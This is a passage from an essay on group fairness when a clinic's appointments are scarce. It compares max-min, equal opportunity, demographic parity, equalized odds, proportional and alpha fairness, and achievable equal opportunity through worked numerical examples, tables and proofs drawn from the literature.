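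People are often not responsible for gaps in their records, as with the American patients who had trouble paying for care. If a clinic uses those records to find as many positives as possible overall, people who received too little care in the past may receive less again. Bachmat and Livni Navon give similar examples from other fields. Less is known about new faculty members who apply for grants than about established ones, and a city that opens a programme for gifted children would not want all of them to come from the same school or neighbourhood. Bachmat and Livni Navon add that professionals who make such decisions themselves sometimes compensate for missing information.

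Max-min also removes the advantage of discarding information about a group to exclude it. When every member of B scores 0.02, a single cutoff gives the group no places, but max-min would give it about 135 of the 140. However, the clinic would then find fewer than 3 positives in each group, compared with 54 in A alone under the total objective. This protection can therefore greatly reduce the number of positives found when the records are nearly useless.

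The guarantee covers groups, not individuals. Of B's 100 positives, 60 score 0.05 or less, and none of those 60 gets a place under the max-min rule either. Defenders of the total objective are right that these people would need better records.

But a clinic that follows max-min has a stronger reason to improve those records. If it could collect enough data on B to identify its high-risk members as well as it identifies A's, the number of positives found would rise from 58 to 70 under the total objective and from 40 to 70 under max-min, with 70 places and 35 positives in each group. Under max-min, patients in A would gain as much as patients in B, because B would no longer need so many places to reach the same result.

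## The case for equal rates, and when it agrees with max-min

Under the max-min division of its 140 places, the clinic finds 20 positives in each group. Many people would say that this equality is what makes the division fair, and that the clinic should aim for it directly. Much of the research on fair machine learning takes this view, requiring a chosen rate, such as the share of positives who receive a place, to be the same in every group. In the clinic, this requirement leads to the same rule as max-min. But the two approaches can disagree sharply when the clinic cannot treat the groups differently.

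### Equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the requirement known as equal opportunity. A rule f satisfies it if, for every pair of groups i and j,

E[f(x) | y = 1, x ∈ Sᵢ] = E[f(x) | y = 1, x ∈ Sⱼ].

In their lending example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, but the requirement does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. In the clinic, a patient who would benefit from an appointment should be as likely to get one in group B as in group A. The total objective is far from meeting this standard. Among the rules that meet it, the max-min division finds the most positives.

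The same paper defines a stricter requirement, equalized odds, which also covers people who would not benefit. Their chance of getting a place must also be the same across groups, so both true-positive and false-positive rates must be equal.

Hardt and colleagues defend these requirements partly because a predictor that makes no mistakes always satisfies them. More accurate predictors meet them more easily, so improving accuracy also helps with fairness. They also argue that the requirements shift the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the decision-maker. Like max-min, the requirements therefore give the clinic a reason to collect better data on B.

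When places are scarce, perfect prediction does not guarantee equal opportunity. Suppose a clinic knew exactly who its 200 positives were, 100 in each group, but had only 140 places. It could give every place to a positive and still violate equal opportunity, for example by serving all 100 in A and only 40 in B. Equal opportunity would require 70 places for each group, and the clinic would still serve 140 positives.

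Equal opportunity is also easy to apply to an existing model. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group, using only the score, the group and data on past outcomes. If the score is continuous, these thresholds are enough for equal opportunity, while equalized odds may also require deciding some cases by lottery.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity limits what their requirements can detect. They call the requirements "oblivious" because they depend only on the statistics of outcomes, groups and decisions, and not on what the features mean or how they are related. They prove that no such test can distinguish between certain situations that people might judge differently, so equal true-positive rates are not enough to show that a rule is fair in every sense people care about. The rates also depend on how accurately outcomes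 are recorded. If a group's records omit many of its diagnoses, as they did for the American patients who had delayed care, the measured rate leaves out the patients whose diagnoses are missing.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity instead requires the selection rate, E[f(x) | x ∈ Sᵢ], to be the same in every group, so a group with half the population gets half the places. The clinic would give 70 places to A and 70 to B and expect to find 35 positives in A and 14 in B.

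| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Positives found in A | Positives found in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total objective | 100 | 40 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Demographic parity | 70 | 70 | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Max-min | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

One reason to prefer demographic parity is distrust of the recorded outcomes. Goethals and colleagues explain that the data treated as the truth often contain gender or ethnic bias, and that there are sometimes grounds to expect the same rates in every group. They connect this argument with the "We're All Equal" view that groups have no innate differences. A clinic can check its selection rates without knowing anybody's outcome, so missing diagnoses don't distort them.

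Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is seriously flawed for two reasons, which they credit to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, decision-makers could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still comply, as long as they select the same percentage of each group. This may happen without ill intent when there is little data on one group. In the clinic, half of A's 70 places go to positives, compared with a fifth of B's. Second, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. The clinic's base rates are equal, so only the first objection applies there.

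Someone who is worried about biased records can accept both points and still prefer demographic parity, because a predictor that matches biased records perfectly also reproduces their errors about who would benefit. The choice between the two requirements depends largely on how much the clinic trusts its records.

### Why max-min usually makes benefits equal

The max-min objective doesn't require equality, but it usually produces equal benefits, as it did in the clinic. There is a short argument for why this happens.

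Suppose that a rule f uses the full capacity but gives some group H a larger benefit than the worst-off groups. The clinic multiplies the chance of a place for everyone in H by 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. H's benefit falls by the same proportion, so if ε is small enough, it stays above the old minimum. This frees some places, which the clinic gives to the worst-off groups by raising each member's chance from f(x) to f(x) + η(1 − f(x)). It chooses η so that the freed places are exactly used up. In the count version, the benefit of a worst-off group i rises by

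η E[(1 − f(x))y | x ∈ Sᵢ].

The expectation is the number of positives per member that the group was missing. If it is above zero in each of the worst-off groups, they all gain and no group is left at the old minimum, so the original rule f can't have been a max-min rule.

A max-min rule therefore gives every group the same benefit if each worst-off group can gain from extra places and F contains the adjusted rule. The same argument works for true-positive rates, because a group's benefit divided by its base rate rises and falls with the benefit itself.

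Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a formal version for true positives per member, which appears as Claim 4.3 in their paper. It has three conditions:

- The capacity c is below 0.5.
- F is closed under group post-processing. This means that if f is in F, the clinic may also use any rule that gives person x a place with probability τ(f(x), g(x)), where g(x) is the person's group and τ is any function with values from 0 to 1.
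- The population is non-degenerate at capacity 2c. If a rule in F gives a certain place to at least a share 1 − 2c of the population, some of the people it serves in every group must be positives.

Under these conditions, a max-min rule with capacity c satisfies

E[f(x)y | x ∈ Sᵢ] = E[f(x)y | x ∈ Sⱼ] for all groups i and j.

The proof also transfers chances of a place from a better-off group to the worst-off ones. To keep every probability at or below 1, it gives the extra chances only to people who don't already have a very high chance. The rule has places for only a share c of the population, so at most a share 2c can have a chance that high. The non-degeneracy condition ensures that the remaining people include positives from every group.

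The clinic easily meets these conditions. Its capacity is 1.4%, so the last condition concerns rules that leave out at most 280 people, and no such rule based on score and group can miss all the positives in A or B. But the condition would fail if the clinic also had a minority group of 250 patients, because a rule could serve more than 97.2% of the population and still leave out the whole group. Even then, the max-min benefits might be equal, because the simpler argument above only requires the worst-off groups to contain positives who aren't certain of a place.

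Lemma 4.4 in the same paper assumes the conditions of Claim 4.3 and also that the groups have equal base rates. Under these assumptions, the max-min rules are exactly the rules that find the most positives while satisfying equal opportunity. When base rates are equal, groups have the same number of true positives per member if and only if they have the same true-positive rate. Once every group has the same benefit, the lowest benefit equals the average benefit, so maximising one maximises the other. When base rates differ, equal opportunity agrees with the rate version of max-min but not with the count version.

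Goethals and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route. In their Proposition 1, they show that minimising the largest harm any group suffers makes the groups' harms equal, provided that a group's harm falls strictly as its selection rate rises and the overall selection rate can't exceed some limit r. The harm could be the share of positives the clinic misses. They first show that all the places must be in use, since a spare place could help a worst-off group. They then show that if one group suffered less harm than another, moving places between them would reduce the largest harm.

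The argument also works only if harm changes gradually as places move between groups. If the clinic can only move whole places and can't use lotteries, the groups may end up slightly unequal. Another exception is a group that already has a place for every positive, because more places can't reduce the share it misses.

Proposition 1 covers more than true positives. If a clinic regards a place as a benefit whether or not the patient turns out to need it, the harm is the share of a group's members who are turned away, and max-min leads to demographic parity. The argument doesn't carry over directly to harms that grow as a group gets more places, such as the share of its places that are wasted. The clinic could minimise those harms by serving nobody, so Goethals and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of places.

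### When separate cutoffs are not allowed

The equalisation argument relies on the clinic's freedom to raise one group's chances and lower another's. Decision-makers often don't have that freedom. Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended "race norming", in which test administrators reported an applicant's score relative to other people of the same race. The resulting provision of the U.S. Code (2011) makes it unlawful for employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer with 140 jobs to fill therefore couldn't equalise true-positive rates by giving each racial group its own cutoff on a test.

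Sometimes the only obstacle is that nobody has recorded people's groups. The OxonFair software by Delaney and colleagues can then train a second model to predict each person's group and set thresholds for the predicted groups. That makes F larger in practice, but it wouldn't help a decision-maker who is forbidden to treat groups differently.

Suppose the clinic must follow a similar restriction. Its rule may depend on the score but not on the group, and a person with a higher score may never have a smaller chance of a place than a person with a lower one. The second part rules out the unrestricted max-min rule, which gives people who score 0.50 a 40% chance and people who score 0.20 a 50% chance. The first part alone would allow that rule, because no score occurs in both groups in this clinic. In a real population the groups' scores would overlap, so ignoring group membership would be a serious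 restriction by itself.

The clinic can build any permitted rule by combining lotteries, each open to everyone above a certain score. The table shows how many positives each lottery finds per 100 places.

| Lowest score allowed to enter | People in the lottery | Positives in A per 100 places | Positives in B per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
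| 0.10 | 700 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 1,500 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.005 | 5,500 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Any score | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As before, the max-min rule is the single lottery among people who score at least 0.20, which finds 23.3 positives in A and 18.7 in B. The clinic can't close the remaining gap by moving places from A to B, because that would give people who score 0.50 a smaller chance than people who score 0.20.

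Equal opportunity now leads to a very different result. In most of these lotteries, the clinic finds more positives in A. It finds more in B only when the lottery is open to everyone who scores at least 0.005, so it has to use that lottery to equalise the numbers. The best combination gives out 110 places that way and the other 30 by a lottery among people who score at least 0.05. The clinic finds 1.8 positives in A and 2.0 in B through the first lottery, and 1.8 in A and 1.6 in B through the second, for a total of 3.6 in each group.

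This is the best rule with exactly equal rates. There are only two constraints, the capacity and the equality of the rates, so the clinic never needs to combine more than two lotteries, and comparing pairs is enough. For example, replacing the 0.05 lottery with the one for scores of at least 0.20 finds 3.4 positives in each group. A single lottery among all 10,000 people also satisfies equality but finds only 1.4 in each.

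Under the exactly equal rule, the clinic finds about 7 positives instead of 42, and both groups do much worse. More than half of the places go to people in B who have a 0.5% chance of benefiting. Max-min rules out such a result when another is better for every group, because raising every group's benefit raises the minimum.

A supporter of equal opportunity could relax the requirement slightly. If the clinic tolerated a difference of one percentage point between the true-positive rates, it could find about 16 positives, 8.7 in A and 7.7 in B. With a tolerance of five points, it could use the max-min rule. This is sensible, but the clinic then needs a way to choose the tolerance. If it chooses by looking at how well each group does, equality is no longer its only standard.

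### Levelling down

"Levelling down" is philosophers' term for reaching equality by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common methods for fair prediction often level down, and that this can rarely be justified in practice.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. The designers first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those about whom the system is least confident. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The designers stop when they decide that going further would cause too many false alarms, but a gap remains. They can close it only by reclassifying some White patients from high to low risk, which would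 leave more White patients without follow-up care and benefit no Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain how developers arrive at this result without intending it. Equal opportunity requires only that true-positive rates match, and they can match at 90% or at 10%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the requirement. Closing a gap loses the least accuracy when they change uncertain decisions in both groups, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other. Raising the worse-served group to the level of the better-served one would mean changing decisions the model is more confident about, so overall accuracy would fall further.

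They tested this with example code from two widely used packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the methods reduced the gap between men and women by improving the rate for one group and lowering it for the other. The researchers caution that developers usually report only the difference between the groups' rates, so it is hard to tell who gained or lost, or whether the losses were necessary. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image classifiers had improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true-positive rate of every group.

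The levelling-down objection changes when the number of places is fixed, because places taken from one group can go to another. In the cancer example, nobody else receives the follow-up appointments that White patients lose. But when the clinic moves from the total objective to equal opportunity, B gains the 60 places that A loses, and the number of positives found in B rises from 8 to 20. A's patients still have a complaint, but they can't say that their loss helps nobody. Goethals and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the critique of levelling down, accept that such rebalancing is often necessary when resources are limited, but say that deliberately leaving places unused would be a form of levelling down.

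Using every place isn't a complete safeguard. In the restricted clinic, the exactly equal rule fills all 140 places, yet both groups do far worse than they could. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a model can't tell which group a person belongs to. A method that enforces equality may then raise or lower performance for every group, so even the disadvantaged group may not gain.

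They recommend setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. Setting that minimum as high as possible gives the max-min rule.

Some egalitarians reply that equality matters in itself. On this view, it is bad for one group to be worse off than another through no fault of its own, even if removing the difference helps nobody. A strict egalitarian cares only about equality and would prefer 3.6 positives in each group to 23.3 in one and 18.7 in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues use a lifeboat example to show how demanding this position is. The boat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard, and the equal outcome is for all three to drown.

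Few egalitarians are strict in this sense. Most are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare. A pluralist can say that the exactly equal rule is better in one respect, because it removes a gap of 4.7 percentage points, and still reject it because the clinic would find about 35 fewer positives. This makes the levelling-down objection much weaker as a refutation of egalitarianism. The philosopher Campbell Brown has also challenged the objection's proponents to explain what it means for one outcome to be better than another in some respect.

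Equality may also be valuable for its effects, such as less stigma or less resentment between groups. A clinic could have reason to give up a few true positives if patients in B would otherwise lose trust in it and stop coming. But Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity, and they find that researchers in the field don't collect the evidence needed to justify levelling down.

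The pluralist reply therefore supports treating equality as one consideration among several, but gives little support to requiring exact equality. When the clinic can use separate cutoffs, a pluralist may not have to choose between equality and helping the worst-off group, since max-min provides both. Otherwise, the pluralist has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth, and exact equality is hard to justify when it means losing 35 of 42 positives.

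### Equalized odds with a fixed number of places

Equalized odds can cause levelling down in the clinic even when F contains every rule based on score and group. The groups have equal base rates, so equal true-positive and false-positive rates imply equal selection rates, and each group must get 70 places. With 70 places, the clinic can find at most 14 positives in B. Because true-positive rates must be equal, it can then find only 14 in A, though 70 places there could find 35. It could do this by giving about 28 of A's places to people who score 0.50 and the other 42 to people with the lowest scores. The clinic then finds 28 positives in total, and both groups do worse than under equal opportunity.

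Such a rule passes over people with a 50% chance of benefiting in favour of members of their own group who have almost no chance. This violates the principle that nobody selected should have a lower probability of being a positive than an unselected member of the same group. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) calls this principle "within-group fairness". Equal opportunity and demographic parity are compatible with it, because the best rules for both use one threshold per group.

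Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, found further problems with equalized odds when the number of places is fixed. They tested it against three principles, or axioms, from the theory of fair division. Each axiom compares what happens before and after a change in the number of people or places:

- Resource monotonicity: if more places become available, nobody's chance of getting one should fall.
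- Consistency: if some people leave and take their places with them, applying the rule again to everyone else should give them the same chances as before.
- Population monotonicity: if some people leave and the number of places stays the same, nobody who remains should have a smaller chance than before.

The total objective satisfies all three because it works down a single list. Gölz and colleagues prove that equalized odds can be combined with resource monotonicity without losing any true positives, provided the clinic chooses carefully who gets the places within each group. Most natural ways of meeting equalized odds would make some people worse off when places were added.

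Consistency is much harder to satisfy. The only rule that combines it with equalized odds gives everyone the same chance, regardless of score. Suppose everyone in A leaves except the 400 people who score 0.10, and those who leave take their places with them. By consistency, nobody else's chance changes. The 400 are now all of group A, and they have the same chance of a place because they have the same score. That chance is therefore A's true-positive rate, which must equal B's under equalized odds. The same reasoning applies to every other score above zero, so everyone who scores above zero must have the same chance. A parallel argument with false-positive rates covers anyone who scores zero. In the clinic, each person would have a 1.4% chance, and about 3 of the 200 positives would be found.

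The result for population monotonicity is slightly weaker. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying both this axiom and equalized odds can guarantee any fixed fraction of the true positives that the best equalized-odds rule would find. Because this is a worst-case result, they also tested how much the axiom reduces true positives in real data, using the credit scores of 174,047 Americans in four racial groups. They counted people who had not fallen behind on their debts as positives. Equalized odds alone reduced the number of loans that went to positives by less than 3.5%. Adding population monotonicity brought that number close to what a lottery among all applicants would achieve.

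The lottery lost at most 30% in this data because about 70% of the applicants were positives. In a clinic where only 2% of people are positives, a lottery among everyone would find fewer than 3 positives, compared with 58 under the total objective, a loss of about 95%. The small loss from equalized odds in the credit data may be just as unrepresentative of programmes that screen for a rare condition.

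Gölz and colleagues regard their results as a case against equalized odds, but part of the problem extends to equal opportunity and max-min. The consistency argument relies only on equal true-positive rates for everyone who scores above zero. Population monotonicity can also fail. Suppose the 100 people in A who score 0.50 move to another clinic, while the number of places stays at 140. The remaining members of A include 50 positives, who are much harder to identify. To equalise the true-positive rates, the clinic must give 70 places to each group, which brings both rates to 14%. The chance of a place for people in B who score 0.20 then falls from 50% to 35%. Under the total objective, it would have risen from 20% to 70%.

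The clinic would struggle to explain to a patient in B that she has lost her appointment because other people no longer need theirs. Supporters of equal rates or max-min can answer that A's positives have become hard to find, and that its remaining members now have a stronger claim to help. That answer makes sense if the claims of groups come first, but it makes a patient's chances depend on who else is in her group and in every other group. The clinic can avoid the worst practical consequences by setting its rule once a year and filling any cancelled appointment with the next patient from the same group. Max-min does satisfy resource monotonicity when the clinic uses one threshold per group and can equalise the groups' benefits. Extra places raise the benefit that every group can reach, so no group's threshold needs to rise.

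## The case for a compromise between the total and the worst-off

A clinic that switches from the total objective to max-min finds 12 more positives in group B and 30 fewer in group A. Someone who thinks 50 true positives in group A and 8 in group B is too unequal may also think that gaining 12 doesn't justify losing 30. That person could use proportional fairness, which gives extra weight to the group with fewer true positives without giving it absolute priority.

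### Proportional fairness in networks

Like max-min fairness, proportional fairness comes from research on communication networks. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) studied simple rules for raising and lowering users' data rates in a large network and proved that the rates settle around a proportionally fair division.

A division x\* is proportionally fair if switching to any other possible division x would bring percentage gains that add up to no more than the percentage losses. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) writes the condition as

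Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x\*)) / uᵢ(x\*) ≤ 0,

where uᵢ is the benefit to party i.

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, give an example of two links in a row, with one long connection that uses both links and one short connection on each. Suppose each link can carry 6 units of data. The highest total is 12 units, with 6 for each short connection and nothing for the long one. Max-min gives all three connections 3 units, for a total of 9. Mo and Walrand point out that the long connection then uses more of the network's resources than the others. Proportional fairness gives the long connection 2 units and the short ones 4 each, for a total of 10. Compared with max-min, the long connection loses a third of its rate, and each short connection gains a third.

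Group B is in a similar position to the long connection, because each positive the clinic finds there takes more places.

### The version for groups

A proportionally fair division also maximises the sum of the logarithms of the parties' benefits. Bachmat and Livni Navon adapt this form to predictions by treating each group as a party and weighting it by wᵢ, its share of the population. With the capacity limit written in, a rule f satisfies their definition if

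f ∈ argmax { Σᵢ wᵢ log E[h(x)y | x ∈ Sᵢ] : h ∈ F and E[h(x)] = c }.

Equal percentage changes have equal effects on a logarithm, so raising a group's true positives from 10 to 20 counts for as much as raising them from 20 to 40. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the best rule never leaves a group with no true positives if that can be avoided. With 100 places, for example, the clinic would find 25 positives in A and 10 in B, whereas maximising the total would give B no places. But if nobody in some group would benefit from a place, every rule scores minus infinity and the clinic has to leave that group out of the calculation.

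The clinic's two groups are equally large, so maximising the weighted sum of logarithms means maximising the product of the positives found in each. If A gets *a* of the 140 places, this product is 0.5*a* × 0.2(140 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 70. The clinic then finds 35 positives in A and 14 in B. That is 75% more in A and 30% fewer in B than under the max-min division, and 30% fewer in A and 75% more in B than under the total objective.

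Demographic parity requires the same division, but only because of the clinic's numbers. If everyone who gets a place within a group has the same score, that score only adds a constant to the logarithm, so two groups of equal size get the same number of places. With 700 places, the clinic would run out of high scorers, and proportional fairness would give 450 places to A and 250 to B.

With 140 places, someone who scores 0.50 has a 70% chance of an appointment and someone who scores 0.20 has a 35% chance. Unlike max-min, this rule gives the higher scorer the better chance, so the clinic could use it even if barred from considering group membership and from giving a higher scorer a smaller chance than a lower scorer.

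The count and rate versions of this objective also lead to the same rule, even when base rates differ, so the clinic doesn't have to choose between them. The logarithms of the two measures differ only by the logarithm of the base rate, which no allocation rule can change.

### Why the weights matter

Suppose someone divides B into two halves by tossing a coin for each member. Under any rule that ignores the coin tosses, each half has the same expected true positives per member as B. Each half has half of B's weight, so the two new terms add up to the old one and the objective is unchanged. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove this for random splits into parts of any size. Without the weights, B would count twice, and the clinic would have to give it two-thirds of the places.

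The result doesn't extend to splits that are related to people's scores. If B's 200 highest scorers became a separate group, they would have 2% of the weight and get about 3 places. The rest of B would get about 67 places, and the number of positives found among B's original members would fall from 14 to about 4. A clinic that uses proportional fairness still needs a good reason for how it draws its groups.

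### The total, with a penalty for inequality

Proportional fairness combines the total objective with a penalty for unequal benefits, as a short calculation shows. Let Bᵢ be group i's true positives per member and T the true positives per member of the whole population, so that T = Σᵢ wᵢBᵢ. Group i's share of all true positives is

qᵢ = wᵢBᵢ / T.

It follows that Bᵢ = T × qᵢ/wᵢ. Taking logarithms and averaging with the weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, gives

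Σᵢ wᵢ log Bᵢ = log T − Σᵢ wᵢ log(wᵢ/qᵢ).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from w to q, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Here it compares the groups' shares of the population with their shares of the true positives. When max-min gives every group the same benefit per member, these shares match, so the penalty is zero.

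Under the total objective, A has half the clinic's population but 86% of its true positives, so the penalty is large. Without the logarithms, the clinic maximises the number of positives found multiplied by e⁻ᴰ, where D is the divergence. Bachmat and Livni Navon therefore describe the penalty as multiplicative, whereas the more usual method subtracts a penalty from the total.

| Rule | Positives found | e⁻ᴰ | Product |
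|---|---|---|---|
| Total objective | 58 | 0.69 | 40.0 |
| Proportional fairness | 49 | 0.90 | 44.3 |
| Max-min | 40 | 1.00 | 40.0 |

By this measure, the total objective and max-min happen to be equally good in the clinic, and proportional fairness is about 11% better than either.

The penalty measures distance from equal benefits, which is not always the same as distance from max-min. If the clinic can't use separate cutoffs, the max-min rule leaves the groups with unequal benefits, so it has a small penalty. The exactly equal rule has no penalty, but the clinic wouldn't choose it because its total is so low.

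Proportional fairness also fell between the other two objectives when Bachmat and Livni Navon simulated groups with equal base rates and places for 1% of the population. It divided the places about equally and found about 1.3 positives per 10,000 people, compared with 1.6 under the total objective and 1.1 under max-min.

### At least half of the highest total

The number of true positives lost under max-min has no general limit. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, with two groups of equal size and a calibrated score, choosing a predictor by proportional fairness finds at least half as many true positives as maximising the total. Any calibration error weakens this guarantee by at most the size of the error.

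For the proof, suppose the total objective gives more places to group 1 than proportional fairness does. Let V₁ and V₂ be the numbers of positives that the proportionally fair rule finds in groups 1 and 2, and let n₂ be the number of places it gives to group 2. Let s₁ be the score of the next person in line in group 1, and s₂ the lowest score with a place in group 2.

1. At the proportionally fair solution, moving a place from group 2 to group 1 can't bring a net percentage gain, so s₁/V₁ ≤ s₂/V₂.
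2. Everyone with a place in group 2 scores at least s₂, so V₂ ≥ n₂s₂.
3. Combining these gives V₁ ≥ s₁V₂/s₂ ≥ n₂s₁.
4. The total objective can move at most n₂ places to group 1, and each finds at most s₁ more positives there. It therefore gains at most n₂s₁, which is no more than V₁.

The highest possible total is therefore at most 2V₁ + V₂, which is no more than twice V₁ + V₂.

The clinic does much better than this, since 49 is 84% of 58. But the loss can be close to half. Suppose 140 people in A scored 0.50 and everyone in B scored 0.02. Maximising the total would find 70 positives in A. Proportional fairness would give half the places to B and find 35 positives in A and 1.4 in B. Together, these are 52% of the highest total.

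When the groups differ in size, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the group that the total objective favours. If a clinic has a small, well-documented group and a large, poorly documented one, and the total objective favours the small group, the guarantee is weak. It is only a tenth if the small group is a tenth of the population. The guarantee also depends on measuring benefit by true positives. Bachmat and Livni Navon note that with other measures the loss may have no limit.

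### An earlier use in classification

Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair for All*, had already applied proportional fairness to prediction, though without a fixed number of places. They wanted to protect groups that nobody had identified in advance. Their classifier chooses at random among a set of available models, with probabilities that maximise

Σᵢ log uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the probability of classifying person i correctly. Here each person is a separate party.

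In one example, people have two visible traits, a and b, and a hidden feature such as gender. Trait a perfectly predicts the right job for people of one gender, and trait b does so for the other. An employer that always uses a classifies everyone of the first gender correctly but only half of the second. The proportionally fair classifier uses each trait half the time and is right 75% of the time for both genders, without knowing anyone's gender.

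Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that if some available model classifies a group perfectly, their classifier's accuracy for that group is at least the group's share of the data. By the condition on percentage changes, switching to the group's perfect model can't bring a net percentage gain, so the sum of 1/uᵢ over the group can't exceed the number of people in the data. The average of uᵢ in the group must then be at least the group's share.

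No classifier can guarantee higher accuracy for every such group in every case, but the guarantee is weak for small groups. A group with 10% of the data is guaranteed only 10% accuracy, while a coin toss would give 50%. The guarantee is most useful for large groups that nobody has thought to record.

### From the total to the minimum in one family

Proportional fairness is one of many possible compromises. Mo and Walrand put them into a family with a single parameter, α (alpha), which sets how strongly the rule favours those with less. For groups weighted by size, an alpha-fair rule maximises

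Σᵢ wᵢBᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

when α is not 1, and Σᵢ wᵢ log Bᵢ when α is 1. Setting α to 0 gives the total objective, and setting it to 1 gives proportional fairness. Mo and Walrand prove that in networks the solution approaches max-min as α grows without limit, whatever positive weights the parties have. Their version of max-min is leximin. The formula that Li and colleagues used for federated learning comes from the same family.

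In this family, giving a place to someone in group i with score p adds an amount proportional to p/Bᵢ^α to the objective, so each group's threshold is proportional to Bᵢ^α. When α is 0, every group has the same threshold. As α rises, the threshold of a group with fewer true positives per member falls relative to the others.

In the clinic, the people at the two thresholds score 0.50 and 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. The number of positives found in A is therefore 2.5^(1/α) times the number found in B, unless A's highest scorers have all received places. The table shows the results, with fractions of a place allocated by lottery.

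| α | Places for A | Places for B | Positives found in A | Positives found in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 85.8 | 27.1 | 17.2 | 44.3 |
| 5 | 45.4 | 94.6 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 41.6 |
| No limit (max-min) | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.5 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 moves 30 places. Someone choosing α in the abstract would struggle to predict this.

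*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) explains α as an exchange rate. A one-unit gain for the worse-off party makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units by the better-off party, where uⱼ is the larger benefit and uᵢ the smaller. In the clinic, finding one more true positive in B means finding 2.5 fewer in A. With α at 1, the clinic accepts this trade until A's true positives fall to 2.5 times B's, or to about 1.6 times B's with α at 2.

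The same paper objects that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula. A clinic can ask its patients whether a 20-point gap is acceptable, but few would have an opinion on whether α should be 1 or 2.

One answer is that independent arguments support setting α to 1, which gives proportional fairness. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) traces this criterion to John Nash, who derived it in 1950 from axioms about how two parties should settle a bargain. Later economists supported it with models of the bargaining process. But *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) cites axioms for the whole alpha family, so axioms alone don't single out one value. The bargaining arguments are also less persuasive for a clinic, where patients haven't negotiated as groups and the people with the strongest claims may have the least bargaining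 power.

Chen and colleagues apply alpha fairness to individuals instead of groups. Each person has a baseline level of welfare, which rises by a given amount if they receive a place. For any α, the best rule is to rank people by how much selecting them would add to the objective, then select from the top until the places run out. Suppose one person's welfare would rise from 1 to 2 and another's from 2 to 3. The two are tied when α is 0, but the first ranks higher for any α above 0.

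This version helps people who are badly off, whether or not the model has poor information about their group. In the three scenarios that Chen and colleagues examined, raising α meant that more of the disadvantaged group were selected and fewer of everyone else. In one scenario, selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, as when a borrower can't repay a mortgage and is evicted. The share of that group selected then levelled off at two-thirds.

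### Achievable equal opportunity

Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose a compromise based on equal opportunity. Even if the clinic gave all 140 places to B, it could expect to find only 28 of B's 100 positives. It can't expect to find the other 72 this year under any rule, so on this view they shouldn't affect how it divides the places.

The first step is to calculate each group's achievable benefit, the most true positives per member that it could have if the whole capacity were available to it:

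𝒜ᵢ = max { E[h(x)y | x ∈ Sᵢ] : h ∈ F and E[h(x)] = c }.

A rule f satisfies achievable equal opportunity if every group receives the same fraction of its achievable benefit:

E[f(x)y | x ∈ Sᵢ] / 𝒜ᵢ = E[f(x)y | x ∈ Sⱼ] / 𝒜ⱼ for all groups i and j.

If there were places for everyone, each group's achievable benefit would equal its base rate, and the requirement would become ordinary equal opportunity.

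If the clinic gave all 140 places to A, it could find 54 positives, 50 among the people who score 0.50 and 4 among those who score 0.10. If it gave them all to B, it could find 28. Suppose it finds the same fraction k of each group's maximum. Finding 54k positives in A takes 108k places, and finding 28k in B takes 140k. These must total 140 places, so k is 140/248, or about 56%. The clinic gives about 61 places to A and 79 to B, and finds about 30.5 positives in A and 15.8 in B.

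Economists call a similar rule the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have had, and makes that fraction as large as possible. *Operational Research* (2023) describes it as "a kind of normalised maximin". With groups as the parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution finds the most positives of any rule that satisfies achievable equal opportunity. If F is narrow, making these fractions exactly equal could still cause levelling down. The clinic could avoid that by making the lowest fraction as high as possible instead.

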